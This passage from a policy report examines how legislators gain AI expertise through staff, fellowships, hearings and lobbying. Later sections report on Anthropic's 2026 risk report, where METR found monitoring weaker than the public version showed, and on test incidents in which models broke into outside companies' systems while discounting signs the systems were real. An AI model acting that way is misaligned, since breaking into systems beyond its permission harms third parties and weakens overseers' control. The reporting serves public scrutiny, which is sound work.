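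This study's main weakness is that it counts bills. Most bills die in committee, and a legislature does not necessarily benefit from more of them. An aide who talks a member out of a bad AI bill would look unproductive by this measure.

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used a better measure of success, scoring House members from 1997 to 2013 on how far their bills advanced, with more weight for important bills. The average member scored 1. Members whose legislative staff had more years of experience in Congress scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The difference was much larger for committee chairs. About seven and a half extra years of combined staff experience went with a chair's score being one point higher. For new members, five more years of staff experience went with a score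 about 11% higher.

Crosson and colleagues found that having one aide with long experience in Congress helped members legislate, whether or not they were chairs. Having a larger staff or spending more on staff did not help. The study compared each member with his or her own record at other times, so lasting differences in talent between members cannot explain the result. But members might hire experienced aides because they have already decided to legislate more.

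Ommundsen (2023) found similar results in the Senate, where committees were more productive when their senior staff had more experience. Experience among junior staff did not have this effect. The House created a natural experiment in 1995, when its new Republican majority abolished "legislative service organisations", groups of members who shared staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* compared the leaders of these groups with similar colleagues in the same party before and after the change. Few other cases come so close to showing what happens when members lose staff.

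All of these studies measure experience or output, not technical training. An aide with ten years in Congress knows how to get a bill through a committee but may not know whether a test of an AI model means anything. The studies do suggest that a technical specialist would have the most effect on the law working beside an experienced aide in a committee chair's office. That is discouraging for minority members, who cannot chair committees. But the scores give no credit for amendments or for attempts to block legislation, which make up much of an opposition's work, so the studies probably understate what good staff do for a party out of power.

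### Experiments on informing lawmakers

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether information changes what lawmakers do, using a randomized experiment in the lower house of an unnamed US state legislature. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four bills at random, and a staffer for the cross-party veterans' caucus explained them in a private meeting. The staffer used one-page reports that set out the problem each bill addressed, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, and said that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

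Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others. The comparison uses the same legislators for both sets of bills, so differences between legislators cannot explain the gap. Most of the effect came from legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. The briefings helped them act on their existing views but did little to persuade the rest.

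The staffer explained a serious drafting error in one bill, which the sponsor corrected before the final vote. Among legislators who had not heard the criticism, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among those who had, the rates were 16 and 17 percentage points lower. Zelizer is cautious about this result because it concerns a single bill that he singled out afterwards. It suggests that lawmakers listen when an expert finds a flaw, but may keep acting on a criticism that is no longer true. This is a particular danger with AI, where a briefing can go out of date within months.

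*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports an experiment in the same legislature the next year, which tested whether it matters who delivers the information. The caucus staffer and a citizen advocate each briefed legislators in person, giving the same information about 16 new veterans' bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good contacts among the members. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the mix of bills each group happened to get. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect.

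Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a north-eastern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about student aid and building grants and asked them to post their support on social media. The lobbying had no effect either. The comparison between the staffer and the advocate is the most useful part of the study, but it involves only two people, one of whom may have been better at briefing. The north-eastern experiments mostly relied on email, which is easier to ignore than a visitor. Even so, the results favour technical staff who work for the legislature over outsiders with the same facts.

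Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials, mostly mayors, could give up tickets in a prize lottery to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw the results generally moved their own estimates towards them, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

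In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute convention talk on evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. Among municipalities that got no invitation, 32% used them. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised use by only about four points.

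That is a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but reminder letters are cheap and easy, and a mayor can order them without winning a vote. Hjort and colleagues also accept that some mayors may only have needed to hear of the idea, with or without the evidence. Zelizer's bills were also easy to support, since almost nobody in the legislature opposed helping veterans. A law that makes AI companies pay for outside audits has organised opponents and uncertain benefits. Better briefings would probably help supporters of such a law choose a sound bill and drop a badly drafted one. These experiments give much less reason to expect briefings to win over members who oppose it.

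### How the fellowships work

TechCongress, a non-profit, recruits engineers and other technologists, briefly trains them and places them in congressional offices, usually for a year. It began with two fellows in 2016. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* counts 130 fellows so far, of whom 35, or roughly one in four, took full-time jobs in Congress. The figure does not show how long they stayed in those jobs.

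TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine have job descriptions that include AI, in areas such as energy, surveillance, the future of work and national security. None of the descriptions mentions tests of frontier models or loss of control. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft law on frontier AI, has a TechCongress fellow, but he works on consumer protection and privacy.

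The Horizon Institute for Public Service concentrates on AI and biotechnology. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how policy works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to potential host offices, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there for one or two years. Hosts include congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks.

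In 2023 most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said Horizon deliberately keeps pay well below private-sector levels because it wants people who would later accept a government salary. But $105,000 is more than twice what a House member's staffers earn on average, so a fellow who stays on in a junior post may have to take a large pay cut.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and more recently added a group of AI specialists with backing from technology companies. Companies that AI laws would regulate have therefore helped pay for people who advise the lawmakers who write them.

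The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career conservative staff in Congress and the administration. Samuel Hammond, who works there, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in general, "but especially on the right". The foundation also helps run a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Training existing staff avoids the problem of fellows leaving after a year, and these staff already know how to get a bill through. But a part-time programme cannot teach a lawyer to check a company's safety tests.

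### What fellows do in Congress

The fullest evaluation of TechCongress is Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018). Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). Seven fellows had worked on letters from members to agencies or companies, six on hearings, and five on meetings with visitors to the office. Only two had worked on bills, partly because a bill takes longer to pass than a fellowship lasts.

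Supervisors particularly valued having a fellow in meetings where companies and lobbyists made their case, because the fellow could tell when a technical claim was wrong. One fellow noticed within a month that a federal agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Zelizer's briefings show that finding a flaw helps lawmakers most when someone they trust finds it early.

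Technical skill alone was not enough to make fellows useful. One fellow admitted that at first he created more work for colleagues than he saved them. A supervisor said fellows often lacked a "political filter", the sense of whether an issue would matter to voters back home. The fellows disagreed about what made them useful. One with a lot of policy experience credited his success more to being an activist than to being an engineer, while another worried about sounding confident on technical subjects outside his own.

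TechCongress's founder wanted Shorr's evaluation to help improve the programme, and Shorr wrote that he was not trying to judge performance in the usual way. He did not compare host offices with similar offices that had no fellows, and offices that ask for a technologist probably care about technology already. His interviews show that host offices found fellows useful, but they don't show that Congress made better laws because of them. The number of fellows who get permanent jobs is better evidence. House offices have fixed budgets and a limit on staff, so an office that hires a technologist usually has to do without somebody else and must think the expertise is worth having. Still, what a member finds useful may not improve the law.

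### Short courses

Congress does not require its staff to have any formal training. Universities and non-profits offer courses, and staff can attend if their offices let them. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, held a three-day course for congressional staff in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions on subjects from computer chips to health care, robotics and the law. One hour-long session covered making AI safe and robust, and another session covered AI agents. A course like this can teach aides what to ask, but it is not enough to teach them how to judge the answers.

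Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy runs a six-week course for staff from both parties, with funding from the Hewlett and Packard foundations. It teaches them to write laws that agencies can carry out with the technology they have. This is a narrower aim than teaching them to understand AI, but it might improve an AI law more, because agencies have to be able to enforce a law for it to protect people.

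There is little research on whether such courses work. *Expertise Acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2023) studied voluntary courses, held between 2011 and 2021, on how to investigate the executive branch. Offices whose member was staying in Congress sent 36% more staff than offices whose member was in a final term. Staff had good reason to worry about their jobs, since only 30% of those whose member lost or retired still worked in Congress by the end of the next year, against 68% of those whose member won.

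Fong and colleagues conclude that oversight skills are more valuable inside Congress than outside it, so staff learn them only if they expect to stay. People who took the courses stayed longer, but those who planned a career in Congress may have been more eager to take them.

AI training probably makes congressional staff more employable elsewhere, because AI companies, lobbying firms and consultancies all want people who understand both AI and Congress. If so, staff will be glad to learn about AI, but Congress will have to pay them more afterwards or some will leave to become lobbyists.

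### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow straight from OpenAI.

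Critics made two complaints, one of them about money. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and one of the foundation's staff sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licences would entrench a few big companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

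The other complaint was that Open Philanthropy worried most about catastrophic risks from future AI. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that its fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, did not send fellows to chosen offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Horizon also says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Some fellows' work had nothing to do with catastrophe; one helped run the government's free Covid test programme. Open Philanthropy denied that it or its grantees acted for financial gain, and the senators' offices said the members made their own decisions.

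The complaint about money is the weaker of the two. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke out against licences in June 2023, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his charitable work. In 2025 he moved his stake, which had reportedly grown to about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). But the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well, so a smaller conflict remains.

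The complaint about ideas is harder to answer, because a donor can influence a debate by choosing what kind of expert to pay for, without telling a fellow what to say. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates need not hold any particular view. Still, Stretton's and Raji's objections do not show that the fellows gave bad advice. Whether catastrophic risks deserve more of Congress's time depends on the evidence about AI, regardless of who pays the people who raise them.

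In 2024 the complaint also came from the right, when Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders "and not the American people". He accused large AI companies of using the fellows to push an anti-competitive agenda. Cruz was writing about the Biden administration, not Congress. One adviser caught up in the dispute, Benjamin Buchanan, worked in the White House while Georgetown University continued to pay him. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show that the government repaid Georgetown for his salary every month, so he was less dependent on outside money than a congressional fellow whose salary comes from a non-profit.

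### What rules would help

The simplest remedy is disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". To be useful, a public list would have to name each fellow's office, recent employers and shareholdings, as well as the original donors and the non-profit that passes on their money. The same rule could cover courses and trips. At Stanford's course in August, the chief executive of Nvidia spoke at the main dinner, the chairman of Google's parent company spoke at the closing event, and Raji also spoke. Disclosure would let members and voters see who had taught staff, though it would not stop companies from teaching them.

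Stretton wants a much stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on any issue where their funder has policy interests. This would keep nearly every Horizon AI fellow from working on AI, ending the programme in its present form. A narrower rule could bar fellows from matters that single out a funder or a recent employer, such as an investigation or a contract. It would also need to cover some general laws. For example, a licensing law might formally apply to every developer but affect only five companies in practice, and a fellow who had just left one of them should not draft it.

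The Brennan Center proposes screening Congress's outside experts for conflicts of interest before they start work, as federal advisory committees do. Congress could also ask donors to pay into a common fund and let a bipartisan office choose the fellows. Donors would then have no say over the kind of expert they were paying for. This is the best answer to the complaint about ideas, though some donors might stop giving.

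Paying the fellows from public money would remove the conflict with donors. At Horizon's 2023 rate, salaries for all 15 of this year's TechCongress fellows would total about $1.6 million before benefits. Kevin Kosar, who broadly welcomes the fellowships, asks why Congress relies on private money for experts it "can just hire" itself. Zwetsloot hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary. The obstacle is that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to campaign for more.

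## What do hearings and inquiries teach lawmakers about AI?

A committee that has no engineers on staff can question outside engineers at a hearing. Hearings cost the legislature little money, and they put evidence on the public record, where every party can use it. But witnesses decide how much to reveal unless the committee can compel them to disclose more.

### How committees take evidence

US congressional committees hold hearings to study legislation, oversee federal agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, consider the president's nominees. The chair has the final say over who testifies. Witnesses send a written statement in advance and summarise it aloud. Members then take turns questioning them, usually for five minutes each.

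A select committee inquiry in the UK House of Commons can last for months. The committee announces its questions and invites written evidence from anyone. Members and their staff use the replies to choose witnesses for several public sessions, then agree a report with recommendations. Written evidence lets them hear from people they would not have thought to invite. It also helps small groups without lobbyists, because a good submission can end up in the report.

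| | US congressional committee | UK select committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks witnesses | The chair, though the minority can call its own on at least one day | The committee, whose members come from several parties |
| Written evidence | Mostly from invited witnesses | From anyone |
| Oath | Common in investigations; a deliberate lie is usually a crime even without one | Rare; misleading a committee can be contempt of Parliament |
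| Company documents | Subpoena, which courts can enforce | Formal order, which Parliament has few ways to enforce |
| Government reply | None required | Expected within two months |

British ministers can reject every recommendation a parliamentary committee makes, but they have to give written reasons, which the opposition can quote against them. An American president can ignore a congressional committee's report, so the committee has to rely on its power over laws and budgets.

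### Who testifies

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of American witnesses. It covers 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. Federal officials made up a quarter of them. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17%, twice the share from universities and think tanks. Labour unions supplied just over 2%.

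When committees were exploring a subject and had no bill to consider, they invited more academics, think-tank researchers and officials, who tend to offer more analysis. Once there was a bill, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could say how it would affect their members and help build a case for it. If hearings on AI followed this pattern, technical witnesses would testify before there was a definition for them to check.

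Party control also affects whom committees hear from. Committees invited more federal officials when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and relied more on universities, think tanks and Congress's own agencies when government was divided. A committee run by the president's opponents might therefore hear less from government scientists who test AI models, though few people outside the companies know those models better.

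Ban and colleagues also found that after Congress closed OTA in 1995, the committees that had relied most on Congress's in-house research invited far fewer outside scientists, rather than more to make up for the loss. One plausible reason is that a committee needs some expertise to know whom to invite and what to ask. The new House leadership also cut committee staff that year, which may explain part of the drop.

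The study sorts witnesses by employer, so it cannot show whether a particular witness was well informed or honest. Officials have reasons to be selective. Ban, Park and You (2024) studied federal officials who testified between 1961 and 2018 and found that partisan incentives affected the amount and quality of information they gave Congress.

Members do not always use hearings to learn. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, analysed transcripts from 1997 to 2018, separating analytical questions to university and think tank witnesses from grandstanding, or playing to an audience. Members of both parties grandstanded more with these witnesses, especially with those from think tanks and on subjects that divided the parties. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and asked fewer analytical questions, particularly of university scholars. Members whose constituents had less formal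 education also grandstanded more. The transcripts end before AI became a major subject for Congress, so the party difference may not hold for AI.

### Two American attempts to learn about AI

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums with three colleagues, two of them Republicans. The forums were closed to the press and the public. About half of the 22 guests at the first one, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI, ran or had run technology companies. The others included union leaders, civil rights campaigners and a few researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international AI safety survey, attended a later forum on long-term risks.

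More than 60 senators came to the first forum, far more than attend an ordinary hearing, but they could not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to this, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the event a cocktail party for big technology companies. Holding the forum in private may have reduced grandstanding, but it also meant that outsiders could not check what the executives had told senators, apart from the written statements.

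The four organisers published their conclusions in May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left most of the legislation to the Senate's committees. They asked the committees to work out, among other things, when a developer should have to test a model before releasing it. More than two years later, Congress was still divided over whether to regulate frontier AI at all.

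The House set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024. Its members consulted more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. That December they published a report with 89 recommendations, most of them for gradual, sector-by-sector changes. They recommended further study of whether federal law should override state AI laws. Five months later the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years, and the Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

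The task force probably had more effect on its own members than on the House. Its chair, Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote the June 2026 draft law on frontier AI.

### Inquiries in the UK

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has examined AI several times. Its May 2024 report on AI governance found that the government's AI testing institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. After a general election five weeks later, different ministers from those the report criticised had to answer it.

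In 2025 the committee reported on social media and misinformation, after false rumours helped set off riots in England the previous summer. It questioned Google, Meta, TikTok and X, as well as researchers, campaigners and the regulator, Ofcom. The committee asked for a law that would clearly cover generative AI services. Ministers replied that the Online Safety Act already regulated AI-generated content, although an Ofcom official had told the committee that the legal position was not entirely clear. The official's evidence made it easier for MPs to challenge the ministers' answer.

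In its next major report on the subject, in July 2026, the committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology and called for a clearer strategy. US export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The day before the report came out, Oxford Martin School researchers told MPs that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but controls only about 0.1% (*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The committee must have finished its report by then, so the briefing cannot have changed it, but it gave MPs figures for the debate that followed.

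Good witnesses are of limited use when MPs have little time to question them. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a June session on AI and small businesses with a start-up lobbyist, a representative of small firms, an official from the government's innovation agency and an accountant. When an MP asked how many workers in the start-up sector had training in AI, the lobbyist had no figures. The accountant pointed out that no one else had yet raised the risk of leaving AI to run financial tasks unsupervised. With a vote in the chamber approaching, the chair hurried the panel and asked for short advice to the government.

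### Hearings in Canada

Yoshua Bengio told the Canadian House of Commons industry committee in February 2024 that AI with superhuman abilities might arrive within two decades, or even within a few years. He urged MPs to pass the government's AI bill quickly, even if it was imperfect. The committee had already spent months hearing from companies, academics and civil society groups about the bill. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

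Canadian committees have since covered many subjects. Between February and May 2026, the Senate's human rights committee studied AI and economic security. The senators concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Senate of Canada) that the net effect on jobs was still unclear, but that AI could reduce entry-level work for young people and deepen existing inequalities. The House committee on the status of women spent four weeks on AI and heard dozens of witnesses, some of whom asked the government to criminalise the creation of sexualised deepfakes (The Canadian Press, 2026).

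Each of these committees had to learn the basics from scratch. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports that MPs of several parties are now interested in a permanent committee on AI. Its members and staff could build knowledge from one study to the next and follow a slow-moving danger such as loss of control, which does not fit neatly into existing committees' work. But specialists on health or women's rights might leave AI to the new committee, although many of the harms fall within their subjects.

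### What a public document leaves out

Anthropic publishes a risk report arguing that the danger from its models is low, and keeps a fuller version private. METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version of the August 2026 report and gave its conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the possibility that a model is pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

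The private version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A committee that had only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring. Careful questioning might not have helped, because members would not have known what to ask about, and a witness could have repeated the public version without lying.

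Anthropic's public report estimated that AI was speeding up the company's own research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was only just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. With more access, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

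Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason: the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a committee in private. Seeing all the evidence would not have settled the matter, though, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

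### After the security incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during three cybersecurity tests. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 51 House Democrats signed letters demanding explanations from the two companies and called for congressional hearings. Democrats were in the minority, so they could not call the hearings themselves, and a letter does not oblige a company to answer.

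Even an honest answer that week would have been incomplete. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts that METR, an outside organization, had requested, its staff noticed some that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

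Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a setup error that had connected the models to the internet. In its September assessment, however, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that the systems were real. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, later criticised Anthropic over the letter, which it had walked back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

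Warnings from insiders got more attention. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. His resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with bringing three senators with very different views behind one bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that New York City Council speaker Julie Menin had invited him to testify on 5 October alongside AI companies. A city council cannot regulate the industry nationally, but it could hear from an insider and the companies together.

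That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while they believe it punished them for speaking out about safety (Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. In another letter that OpenAI was free to ignore, twenty House Democrats then asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight existed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

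### Powers that would reach the evidence

A subpoena is the most direct way for lawmakers to get information from an AI company. A congressional committee could have subpoenaed the full version of Anthropic's risk report in August and seen what METR saw. If a company refuses, Congress can go to court or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, though either can take longer than a model stays in use. The majority party controls the committee's subpoenas, so without its support the minority can only request information.

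British committees have similar powers on paper, but the Commons last fined anyone in 1666. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before the committee on digital and media policy, which could not compel somebody living in California. When the head of an American software company that was suing Facebook visited London that November with internal Facebook documents, the committee had Parliament's officers make him hand them over. A California court had sealed the documents, but MPs published about 250 pages of them.

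Facebook's experience would make an AI company reluctant to share secrets with a committee, even in private. Committees in both countries can take evidence privately, and a workable deal would let a few members and cleared advisers read a full risk report without publishing it. The committee could then publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on secret evidence, as METR does. But members bound to secrecy could not quote the evidence in a debate, which would frustrate an opposition party trying to change a law.

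Members would also need help to understand what they read. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models itself, and it reported a separate incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model, so it does not depend entirely on what companies disclose. But its access rests largely on voluntary agreements, and British officials who appear before committees speak for ministers. A committee would get franker advice if the law let the institute's scientists brief it in confidence without a minister's approval. METR could also help. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal systems much like an employee's. But the company grants that access, and Congress has no say over its terms.

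Insiders can tell a committee which documents to ask for. In the UK, an Act of 1892 makes it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company may build a dangerous model without breaking any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. It does not list private evaluators among the recipients, such as METR, the body at the centre of Korbak's dispute.

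A subpoena can also help insiders testify, because a confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from answering one, and an employee compelled to testify is harder to accuse of leaking. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Legal protection for insiders would weaken that control, and a committee would not need to know in advance which documents to demand.

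## What happens when campaigners and companies brief lawmakers?

Most lawmakers do not sit on a committee that examines AI, so they are more likely to hear about it from a company or campaign group that asks for a meeting, presents its own facts and wants their help.

### Lobbying as free labour

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mainly give lawmakers who already agree with them free help, such as research, news of how colleagues will vote, and draft amendments. People often suspect lobbyists of buying lawmakers' votes or changing their minds, but Hall and Deardorff thought neither idea explained why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies.

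Hall and Deardorff treat a lawmaker's time as a budget. Suppose an MP has ten hours a week for policy and cares equally about buses and AI. An AI amendment would take 20 hours to prepare, so the MP works on buses. If a campaign group does 15 of those hours, the MP can finish the amendment and still have five hours for buses. The help doesn't change the MP's opinions, but it reduces the time needed to act on one of them. An MP who opposed the amendment would have no use for the help, so lobbyists concentrate on lawmakers who already agree with them.

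If Hall and Deardorff are right, outside help should matter more on AI than on most subjects, because few offices can do the technical work themselves. Opposition parties should value that help especially, since they have no civil servants. Debate would also favour whichever side could offer lawmakers the most free staff time, even if nobody changed their mind.

The theory assumes that lawmakers know what they want. Many have no settled view on AI, and their first briefing may give them one.

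### What companies spend

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million and OpenAI about $1.8 million, though Meta's figure covers every subject it lobbies on, not just AI. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists that year, according to a count García Martínez quotes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Only 18 worked for OpenAI, and many of the others probably spent little time on AI.

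Technology companies and investors also planned to put up to $200 million into two super PACs, campaign funds with no spending limits, before the 2026 midterm elections. They wanted to unseat politicians they thought did not support AI development enough. Hall and Deardorff's theory does not cover this kind of pressure, which targets lawmakers who disagree with the donors.

British companies do not have to publish what they spend on lobbying, but ministers publish lists of their meetings. An evaluation by lgonza and a co-author counted 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities across nearly all tasks), had about one meeting with ministers. The department responsible for AI heard from 8.7 industry voices for every voice from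 outside the industry. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers rather than ministers. The count also omits MPs' own meetings, ministers' political advisers and informal contact, so the true totals are higher. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and some of these meetings may have been about investment instead of safety rules.

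### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI began approaching UK parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff worked full-time on the campaign. One of them, Leticia García Martínez, had given 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 to politicians and 14 to their staff. About two-fifths were for MPs, a third for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

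ControlAI asked the people it briefed to sign a short public statement. Its *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. When ControlAI first showed the text to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster. At least one, the former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, was not new to the subject.

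Of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings held by May would account for about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signatures probably came by other routes. García Martínez recalls that once 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with only five to ten signatures.

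Two House of Lords debates followed in January 2026, one on an international moratorium. On 8 January a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament (2026)). These were ControlAI's goals, but the peer traced his interest to a book he had read long before the group existed. He is a good example of the sympathetic lawmaker in Hall and Deardorff's theory.

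ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in a similar period.

### The amendment on last-resort powers

During one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, saying it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know". ControlAI began offering lawmakers specific next steps, including help with legislation.

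On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher who had signed the statement, tabled amendment NC12 to a government cyber security bill, with advice from ControlAI. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could appeal to the High Court. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, and eight of them appear on ControlAI's public list of supporters. The group's help therefore seems to have turned MPs who already agreed with it into sponsors of legislation, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

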